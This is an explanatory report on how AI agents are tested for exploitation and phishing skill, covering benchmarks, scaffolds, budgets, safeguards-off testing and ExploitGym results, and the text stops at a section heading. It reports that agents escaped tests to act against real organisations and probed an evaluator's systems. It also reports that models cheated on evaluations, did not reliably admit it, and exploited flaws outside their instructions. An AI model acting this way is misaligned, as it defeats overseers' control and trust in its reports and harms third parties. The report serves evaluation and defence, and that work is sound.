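# Offensive Cyber Capability of AI Agents: What Tests of Exploitation and Phishing Have Found

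## What offensive cyber tests of AI agents try to find out

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into computer systems without permission, either through flaws in their software or by deceiving the people who use them. AI companies, government institutes and security firms test AI models for this ability. In a typical test, they give a model a computer, some tools and a target, and record how far it gets. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and use the results to decide what protections it needs and which users may have access without those protections.

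### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what the software should forbid. For example, an online shop's website has a vulnerability if any customer who logs in can open other customers' invoices. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability that breaches security, such as a short program that downloads all the invoices. Getting from flaw to exploit is easy in this example, but in a web browser or an operating system it can take an expert a long time, because many flaws there only crash the program, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes specialized skill.

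A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. When a phone manufacturer learns that criminals are using one, it releases a fix and tells everyone to install it immediately. A mitigation is a general defence, built into software or hardware, that makes flaws harder to exploit, including undiscovered ones. For example, browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, so a bug in the code that displays a page does not by itself give an attacker access to the computer's files. Testers can leave mitigations on or remove them, and a high score means much less if they were removed.

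Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to give something away or let the attacker in. Probably the most familiar example is a text about an unpaid parcel fee, sent to thousands of phones with a link to a false payment page. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. For example, a school's bookkeeper might receive an email that names the firm repairing the roof and gives "new" bank details for the next instalment.

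An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or browser, that works towards a goal over many steps. For example, a chatbot can explain how to book a train, while an agent can look up the timetable, compare fares and fill in the form itself. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In the train example, it passes the model's clicks to the browser and records the fares the model has found.

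An agent's scaffold affects its results. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built an agent that worked in a loop. The model wrote one command, the scaffold ran it on a Linux machine, and the output went into the model's memory along with the previous two rounds. They then tried other scaffolds, including one with a fuller terminal and one with web search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with these additions and GPT-4o did worse. Because a score depends on both the model and the scaffold, scores from different testers are hard to compare.

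### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a sequence of stages, and they have drawn up several standard lists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, names the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK among those that AI companies borrow when they work out how someone might misuse a model. The lists differ in how finely they cut. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report, has seven stages, but four are enough to follow the tests:

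1. Research: the attacker learns what software the target runs, who works there and who deals with whom.
2. Entry: the attacker gains control of a first machine or account.
3. Wider access: from that foothold the attacker collects passwords, acquires higher privileges and moves to other machines.
4. Goal: the attacker copies the data, stops the equipment or does whatever else the attack was for.

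Exploitation and phishing are two ways to get into a system. Exploitation uses a flaw in software, such as a company's mail server, while phishing tricks a person, for example into typing a password into a fake login page. Either can work without the other, and both can also be used later, when the attacker wants access to a second machine or a more senior person's account. Some break-ins require neither, because a password is weak or has already leaked. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

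Most tests cover only part of this sequence, so it is easy to read too much into a pass. The first two simulated company networks from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) start with the attacker already inside, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Completing one shows a good deal about a model's ability to widen its access, but not whether it could have broken in.

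### Capability, propensity and misuse risk

People arguing about these tests often conflate three questions: whether a model can carry out an attack, whether it would do so without being asked, and whether it would help people who mean harm. The answers can differ for the same model.

Most offensive tests measure capability. The testers tell the model to attack, give it the tools, and often switch off the filters that block misuse in the public version. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the tests are set up this way to measure what the underlying model can do.

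Test results can differ greatly from what the public version of a model can do. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the general release, has stricter ones than Mythos, which is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its pre-release tests of both, gives cyber scores only for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. In Fable 5.1, the filters triggered consistently across all the cyber tests and on most interfaces passed the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the public version does about as well on these tests as Opus 4.8.

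Propensity is what a model tends to do without instructions, or beyond what its instructions allow. Capability tests are poor evidence of propensity because testers instruct the model to attack. Anthropic therefore reports attempts at out-of-scope hacking in its assessment of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) rather than in the chapter on cyber skill.

A better-aligned model can still pose more risk. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained that a more skilled model gets harder jobs, more freedom and less supervision, so its rare lapses do more damage. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such a lapse in cyber testing, when agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine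 evaluation in July 2026.

Misuse risk depends not only on the model but also on who can get hold of it, what they could already do without it, and how well their targets defend themselves. Researchers use the word uplift for how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means available. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives an example in which tests of uplift and capability had different results. In an earlier RAND study, people attempted hacking tasks with the AI models of 2025. The study found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never succeeded at the harder tasks. When RAND researchers gave the same tasks to agents running on Claude models of early 2026, the agents solved each one in under an hour.

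The RAND team concludes that novices can now do much more. That is plausible, but the retest measured agents rather than novices, and it also used newer models than the original study. The retest does suggest that a study of people using chatbots can go out of date within a year.

Misuse can also grow without new techniques. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency added that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The attacks changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost. A test of whether a model can do something difficult would miss most of these changes, yet AI companies most often rely on capability thresholds to decide which models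 need stronger safeguards.

### Why defenders need the same skill

Software makers cannot fix a flaw until someone finds it, and a working exploit is the strongest proof that the flaw deserves attention. This is why companies have long paid specialists to attack their systems, a practice called penetration testing. Security professionals call this skill dual-use because attackers and defenders find flaws in the same way.

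There are already many examples of AI being used for defence. In 2024 an agent in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite, according to testimony to a US House subcommittee by the head of the Frontier Model Forum (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud platform, and fixed several real ones. The NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing.

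Attackers have an advantage over equally skilled defenders because they can use a flaw as soon as the exploit works, while defenders have to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and install it on every affected machine. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expected attacks to grow as a result. Phishing skill is also less useful for defence than exploitation skill. Employers send staff mock phishing messages as training, but making those messages more persuasive does not fix a vulnerability.

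Developers can't remove the harmful uses of the skill without losing the useful ones, so they try to sort requests and users. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored three categories of request: prohibited uses, such as building a computer worm; high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit; and ordinary dual uses, such as detecting vulnerabilities. It didn't block these requests because the first users were vetted defenders. For models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, exploit development.

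### From puzzles to real software and whole networks

The early tests came from capture-the-flag contests, a hobby in which teams break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The contests range from beginner events for high-school students to expert events with large cash prizes. They suit AI testing because a computer can check whether the agent submitted the right flag.

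For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 such tasks from four contests held between 2022 and 2024, covering areas including cryptography, web security and the analysis of programs without their source code. They measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original contest. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, so that an agent could earn partial credit.

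Eight models were tested in 2024. Without those intermediate questions, the best of them solved only tasks that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes or less.

Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, testing Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of the tasks at least once in thirty tries, according to its system card, as cited in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task it was given in all ten attempts. Meserole told Congress that the model had completed all of Cybench, but Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because its infrastructure could not accommodate the rest. The company concluded that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative".

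Researchers call this saturation. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, a test can no longer rank them or measure further progress. Some of the later Cybench scores may also reflect memorization, since solutions to old contest tasks are posted online and end up in training data. Memorization probably doesn't explain much of the rise, because AISI saw a similar rise on its own tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026).

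AISI also tracks time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80% success had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt, even though AISI had capped the amount of text the model could process at a fairly low level. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

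However, a perfect score on puzzles doesn't show that an agent can carry out a real intrusion. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that the field was still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells AI attack testing, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but testers at AISI make much the same point. Each capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines.

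Testers have responded by moving to real software and whole networks. In CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, agents try to reproduce known flaws in real open-source programs. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym in April 2026. By September, Anthropic had retired that test as saturated too, in favour of harder ones such as ExploitGym, in which agents must turn known flaws into working exploits. AISI has built a series of cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack.

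As of December 2026, the strongest models can find zero-days in real software, write working exploits and take over a simulated network with fairly strong security, all without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

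## How a test is set up: target, information, tools, safeguards and scoring

A result such as "solved the range in every completed run" depends on the test as well as the model. The testers chose the network, decided what to tell the model, gave it tools and a budget, disabled its safeguards and defined what counted as solving, and changing any of these could have changed the score.

In *FrontierCyber*, the testing company Irregular's benchmark built on real systems, each task's setup has three parts: an environment (the system under attack), an objective (the security outcome the agent must reach) and a configuration (the access, tools, information and budget the agent starts with).

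*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much some of these choices matter. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission took part. For the cyber part, they ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 capture-the-flag tasks. The models made ten attempts at each task, and the testers then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. Model E succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth on Cybench.

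### The target

The easiest target for testers to work with is a system with a deliberate flaw, as in most capture-the-flag tasks. They know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is, and they can repeat the test exactly. Scores tend to be higher than on real software because the system is small and the flaw is designed to be found. Success is evidence of a particular skill, such as breaking a badly designed cipher.

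The target can also be an old version of a real program with a publicly known flaw. The agent has to work with real code, but its training data may have included a description of the flaw. Success shows that the agent can turn a documented flaw into an attack, which is useful against anyone who has not installed the fix. It does not show that the agent could have discovered the flaw.

Tests on current software measure whether an agent can discover flaws. FrontierCyber includes up-to-date versions of widely used programs, such as the database PostgreSQL, as well as physical phones, and Irregular does not plant any flaws in them. Success is harder and is strong evidence of ability, but a failure is ambiguous because there may be no usable flaw within reach. Irregular therefore estimates each task's difficulty beforehand and revises the estimate after seeing how models perform. The difficulty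 also changes as flaws become public, so Irregular compares only models tested at the same time on the same version of the benchmark.

Tests on whole networks measure whether an agent can combine many steps, and what a success shows depends on what the network contains. AISI describes its first two ranges as small and undefended, so a success there is little evidence that an agent could break into a company whose security staff would notice the intruder and respond.

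### Information, tools and internet access

Hints make a task easier and so tend to raise the score. FrontierCyber gives no hints. It specifies the outcome the agent should reach, but not which flaw to use. A score with hints indicates what the agent could do for someone who already knows where to look, while a score without them is better evidence of what it could do alone.

The style of the instructions seems to matter little. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from prompts that told the models to reason step by step. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, worsened Model E's results but barely changed Model F's. The researchers recommend short trials on a few tasks to find suitable settings for each model.

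Better tools generally raise scores too. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that the match between model and scaffold changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests that combine attack and defence. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that measuring cyber skill requires giving agents specialist tools for analysing programs as well as a command line. However, when the joint exercise removed the tool for running Python, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. Success fell only slightly, but the amount of text the models processed on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

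In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of web and network attacks, most models ran in their own developers' agent software, such as Codex for GPT-5.5. This setup is close to what a customer would use, but it makes the models themselves harder to compare.

Deciding how much internet access to allow is difficult because agents use it both for ordinary work and to find answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its past test records and found that agents had mostly used the internet to install software packages (*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, 2025). Some read documentation or consulted a public database of factored numbers, as a human would. CAISI now lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites. Full access is closer to a real attacker's situation, but makes it harder to tell whether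 the agent solved the task or looked up the answer.

### Safeguards on or off

In safeguards-off testing, the testers disable the model's misuse filters. With the filters on, a blocked request counts as a failure, so the score doesn't show whether the model lacks the skill or its developer has restricted it. Disabling the filters usually raises the score, sometimes by a lot, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and its unfiltered version.

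A score measured with safeguards off is evidence of what vetted users could do with the model, as could someone who stole it or found a way around its filters. Companies also need this score to decide which safeguards to add, because a test with those safeguards already on would not show whether they are needed. For open-weight models, the score approximates what the public can do, since users run the model outside the developer's control.

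A score measured with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from the model, but not how long the filters would withstand someone determined to defeat them. Measuring that requires a separate test of the safeguards. In July 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic was building a standard benchmark for this with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would measure how much harm a successful bypass allows, because showing only that a bypass exists isn't very informative.

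The joint exercise used both approaches. In its cyber part, a model succeeded by completing the attack, but in another part, on fraud and leaks of private information, a model given a malicious task passed by refusing it.

### Time, tokens and money

Every test needs a rule for when to stop the agent. *AgentCyberRange* allows 150 steps for a web task, 500 for a task inside a network, and two hours for either. Other tests limit spending or the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

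If a model is still improving when it hits the token limit, its score is only a lower bound on its capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated time horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The upward trend in time horizons among models of the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI's estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests at the lower limit, so it partly depends on that limit.

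A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would take: thousands for a minute of work, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

The joint exercise found almost the opposite for its two models. Doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate, even though the model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. The extra tokens may have made little difference because the model repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts.

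These findings are compatible because the models differ in how well they use extra time. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study by AISI with Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Limits that were generous in 2024 can therefore be too low now, and the only way to find out is to raise them until scores stop rising.

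Low spending limits are still useful because they keep results comparable over time. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that they can also separate models that would all score near the maximum with more money. Ideally, testers report the whole curve of success against spending. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the upper end of this curve indicates what well-funded attackers could do, and the lower end what people with little money could do.

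To draw the curve, testers can run the agent once with a high limit instead of once at each limit. They note the point at which it succeeded and count the run as a failure at any limit below that point. This is only an approximation if the agent knows its budget, because it might have worked differently with a smaller one. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents under spending limits, the testers did not tell the agents their overall budget.

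### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task, for an estimated success rate of 20%. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect or predict another, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%.

Researchers call the first figure pass@1 and the second pass@10. Both describe the same model on the same task, so a reported success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also given. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, illustrates this with a 20-sided die. If rolling one particular number counts as success, 100 rolls will include at least one success 99.4% of the time.

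Ten attempts is also a small sample. By a standard calculation, if 2 of 10 attempts succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts could then range from under half to almost certain.

Attempts are often not independent. The 20% may be an average over tasks that differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so nine more attempts at each task add nothing. Results in the joint exercise fell between that extreme and full independence. Model F had mixed results on 57% of Intercode tasks and Model E on 49%, and on all the others the ten attempts had the same outcome. A fault in the test can also make every attempt fail for the same reason. Against a real target, a failed attempt may make the next one harder by alerting the defenders, or easier by teaching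 the attacker something.

A tester comparing two models usually wants the single-attempt success rate, as does a company that needs a tool to work reliably. Criminals who can try hundreds of targets may need only one success, so for them Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, a break-in with a 20% success rate would cost only $50 per success.

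I think Brooker's criticism applies better to products than to attacks, because an attacker can usually tell which attempt worked and ignore the others. But if the first failure would set off an alarm, the attacker's chance of success drops back to 20%.

Testers must also decide whether to use a fixed budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks, none of which covered cybersecurity. On average, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt on every benchmark, by 28 percentage points on medical questions but only 3 on software repair. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget.

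### What counts as success

Success should be defined as something a computer can check and an agent can't easily fake. A hidden flag works well if the agent can read it only by breaking in. BountyBench uses a stricter check for exploits of real flaws. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the exploit must work on the vulnerable version of the software and fail on the repaired one. This shows that the exploit depends on the flaw in question.

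CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce a flaw, which is easier than building the working exploit that ExploitGym requires. A high CyberGym score therefore supports a weaker claim about an agent's offensive capability.

Partial credit shows how far a failed attempt got. In some FrontierCyber tasks, the agent starts from a phone's web browser, which should not be able to see what other apps are on the phone. To check whether the agent can see them anyway, Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never gets the data it was trying to reach. This is evidence of a flaw, but it doesn't show that the agent could complete the attack.

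Letting an agent try again after a wrong answer also raises scores, by 6 to 17 percentage points on the five non-cyber benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested. In the cyber data they reused, the agent received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. This is fairly realistic, since an attacker normally knows when a break-in has worked.

### Human baselines

A model's time horizon depends on whose times the testers use to measure task length. Cybench uses the times of the fastest contest teams, who may be far quicker than an ordinary security professional. Faster human times make tasks look shorter, which gives the model a shorter horizon. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used Cybench times as the main guide for estimating other times, and acknowledged that this may help explain why the horizons were so much lower than METR's for software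 engineering.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

A claim about a model's time horizon must also include the success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) covers a Lyptus Research study that used ten professional security experts. The study put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, for 50% success with two million tokens. AISI usually reports horizons at 80% success, which are shorter for the same model. AISI's example of a complete claim is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite.

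### Writing scope into a test

Professional penetration testers work under written permission that specifies which systems they may attack and what they must not do. An agent's instructions likewise need to specify the permitted targets, the forbidden actions, and what will count as a failure even if the agent reaches the goal.

CAISI found that some of its rules were too loose and others too strict. On Cybench, it had not told agents not to look up answers online. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with a known flaw, it had forbidden them to look up any further information. Agents therefore could not download the software's source code, as human researchers routinely do, so the test risked understating what they could do. Under the new rules, agents may use the source code but not published analyses or exploits of the flaw, and they fail if they cause the required effect by some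 other means.

CAISI advises testers to state every rule they will enforce, and no others. If some models obey an unenforced rule and others ignore it, the scores partly measure obedience. Most tests discard or fail an attempt that breaks a rule, but Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-step attack scenarios, also assesses how well models keep to constraints.

The limits written in the instructions also have to match the environment. If the instructions forbid internet access but the machine is connected, only the agent's compliance keeps it inside the test. Technical barriers matter for safety as well as for accurate scores, since agents reached real systems during several tests in 2026. In the joint exercise, agents sometimes wasted effort trying to call tools that the testers had removed but the instructions still listed.

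### Contamination, impossible tasks and shortcuts

Contamination means that the agent has access to a solution it should not have, either because the solution was in the model's training data or because the agent found it during the test. Both kinds inflate the score. Blocking internet access prevents the agent from looking up solutions online, but not from using ones the model has memorized. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* (2025), some older models' published Cybench scores have been adjusted downwards for contamination. Irregular keeps its own tasks private to avoid the problem, though this also makes them harder for outsiders to check.

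Answers can also leak from the test itself. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file left accessible to them.

Impossible or broken tasks lower scores. In the joint exercise, both models failed one Intercode task on all ten attempts, apparently because the test machine could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Another task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Most of these tasks could still be solved another way, so the faults do not explain every failure, but they probably lowered the scores. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be solved and considering whether to exclude tasks that repeatedly fail because of such faults.

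A broken task can also lead a model to behave strangely. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a misconfigured task that had no solution. The model kept looking for ways around it and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage.

An agent takes a shortcut when it produces the required result without using the skill the test was meant to measure. In CVE-Bench tasks that required making a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw, some agents instead flooded the server with data until it stopped. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, count both shortcuts and looked-up answers as cheating. They found that agents cheated successfully in at least 4.8% of attempts on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench and 0.3% on Cybench. Those rates are low, but a few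 loopholes in a small benchmark can still change a comparison between models.

Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat in some cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

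The main defence against cheating is to read the transcripts, the records of everything the agent did. AISI reviews them by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and both AISI and CAISI use other AI models to flag suspicious passages. Review takes time and doesn't always make a result reliable. For example, AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

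## Turning a known flaw into a working exploit

Once a flaw is public, attackers only have to turn it into a working exploit before their targets install the fix. Several benchmarks test agents on this step. The largest is ExploitGym, released in May 2026.

### Why a crash is not yet an attack

Suppose an image viewer sets aside memory for a 100-character caption but never checks the caption's length. A file with a much longer caption will overwrite whatever the program had stored next to that memory, and the viewer will probably crash. Such a file is enough to trigger the flaw, but an attacker wants the viewer to keep running and carry out the attacker's instructions.

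To get there, the attacker has to know what lies next to the caption in memory and change only the useful part of it. At first the flaw may let the attacker change only a few bytes. The attacker uses that to gain more control, such as the ability to read or change any part of the program's memory, and only then runs code. Each step depends on the one before it and on details of the running program that its source code does not show. Mitigations block some of these steps, so the attacker may need a second flaw to get past them.

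Some flaws, such as one that only lets an attacker crash a program, can't be used to take control of the machine, no matter how skilled the attacker is. Without trying to exploit them, even experts often can't tell these flaws from ones that are just very hard to exploit, which makes scores on exploitation tests harder to interpret.

In tests, Claude Mythos Preview was much better at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. Its 83% on CyberGym was for triggering flaws. Most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, but the agent starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and has to write an exploit. The same model succeeded on those tasks about 21% of the time.

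### How ExploitGym works

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 real flaws in three kinds of software. The academic members of the team designed it, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

The first group has 520 flaws in ordinary programs from 161 projects, including FFmpeg, which processes video, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Another 185 are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The last 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what other programs may do.

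For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, the compiled program, a short description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default the researchers withhold the official fix. This makes the test harder in one way than a real attack on open-source software, where anyone can read the fix once it is out. But providing the triggering input makes the test easier, because real attackers often have to work it out themselves.

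The agent works on one machine and attacks a copy of the program on another. The target machine holds a flag that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. The agent has two hours, with no limit on the number of attempts, and can reset the target to a clean state whenever an attempt breaks it.

To pass, the agent must capture the flag by using the flaw it was given, as its instructions require. A second AI agent checks this by reading the record of the attempt. Without this check, an agent could ignore a difficult flaw and attack an easier one elsewhere in the same program.

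To test the check's reliability, two of the researchers judged a sample of successful attempts themselves. Of the 58 cases they could settle, a judge running on GPT-5.5 matched their verdict in all 58, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 matched it in 56 and was too lenient in the other two. For most models, the team used both judges and sent disagreements to human reviewers. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, it used only the Claude judge, so those two models' scores may be slightly too high, though not by enough to change the ranking.

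### What the first tests found

Wang and colleagues tested seven models, each in agent software such as Claude Code or Codex. They turned off the misuse filters and the main mitigations, and gave each model one attempt per task. They then repeated the successful tasks with the mitigations on. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Model | All tasks (898) | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Solved again with mitigations on |
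|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4%. Opus 4.6, which had solved nearly all of the Cybench tasks a few months earlier, solved under 2% of these.

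Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, which fits the results of the weaker models but not those of the three strongest. Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks in each group, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on V8. The V8 counts are lower mainly because there are fewer V8 tasks. Similar success rates don't prove that the two groups are equally difficult, since the share of flaws that anyone could exploit may differ between them.

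Kernel tasks were harder for every model that solved more than a handful of tasks. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's memory, so its layout is difficult to predict. Many kernel flaws also depend on split-second timing, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one. GPT-5.5 was behind Mythos Preview in the other two groups.

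The two leaders, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved 91 of the same tasks. Mythos Preview also solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. An attacker or defender with access to both would get more exploits than with either one alone.

The two-hour limit was too short for the strongest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each ran out of time on between a quarter and just over a third of the tasks. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 had found nearly all of its exploits within 30 minutes. Counting these longer runs, the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks.

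Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, largely because it gave up. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped after concluding that the flaw was unexploitable. Some of those conclusions were probably right, but the benchmark gives no credit for them.

The costs were low by the standards of professional security work. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, counting failures. Its total spending divided by its 120 successes comes to about $260 per working exploit, compared with about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 cost less per attempt than GPT-5.5, but it succeeded so rarely that each working exploit cost five times as much.

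GPT-5.5 produced no exploits when the researchers restored OpenAI's standard filters. The filters stopped 88% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest never got beyond preliminary investigation. The researchers did not test the filters against someone trying to bypass them. Even without filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23, so some of the failures were due to refusals rather than a lack of skill.

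### Exploits through the wrong flaw

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but got credit for only 157, because it captured the other 69 through a flaw other than the one it was given. GPT-5.5 did the same for 90 of its 210 flags. If every captured flag counted, Mythos Preview would score 25% and GPT-5.5 would score 23%.

In most of the cases the researchers examined, the agent came across a more useful flaw near the original one and switched to it. Less often, it decided the original flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. Finding a different flaw takes real skill, and an attacker could use either one. However, the targets are old versions of well-known programs, so the agent may have remembered some of these other flaws from its training data.

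A software maker deciding how urgently to fix a flaw needs to know whether that flaw can be exploited, which a break-in by another route doesn't show. The 69 and 90 cases also show that the agents did not reliably follow a restriction in their instructions, although the only consequence here was a failed task.

### What mitigations stop

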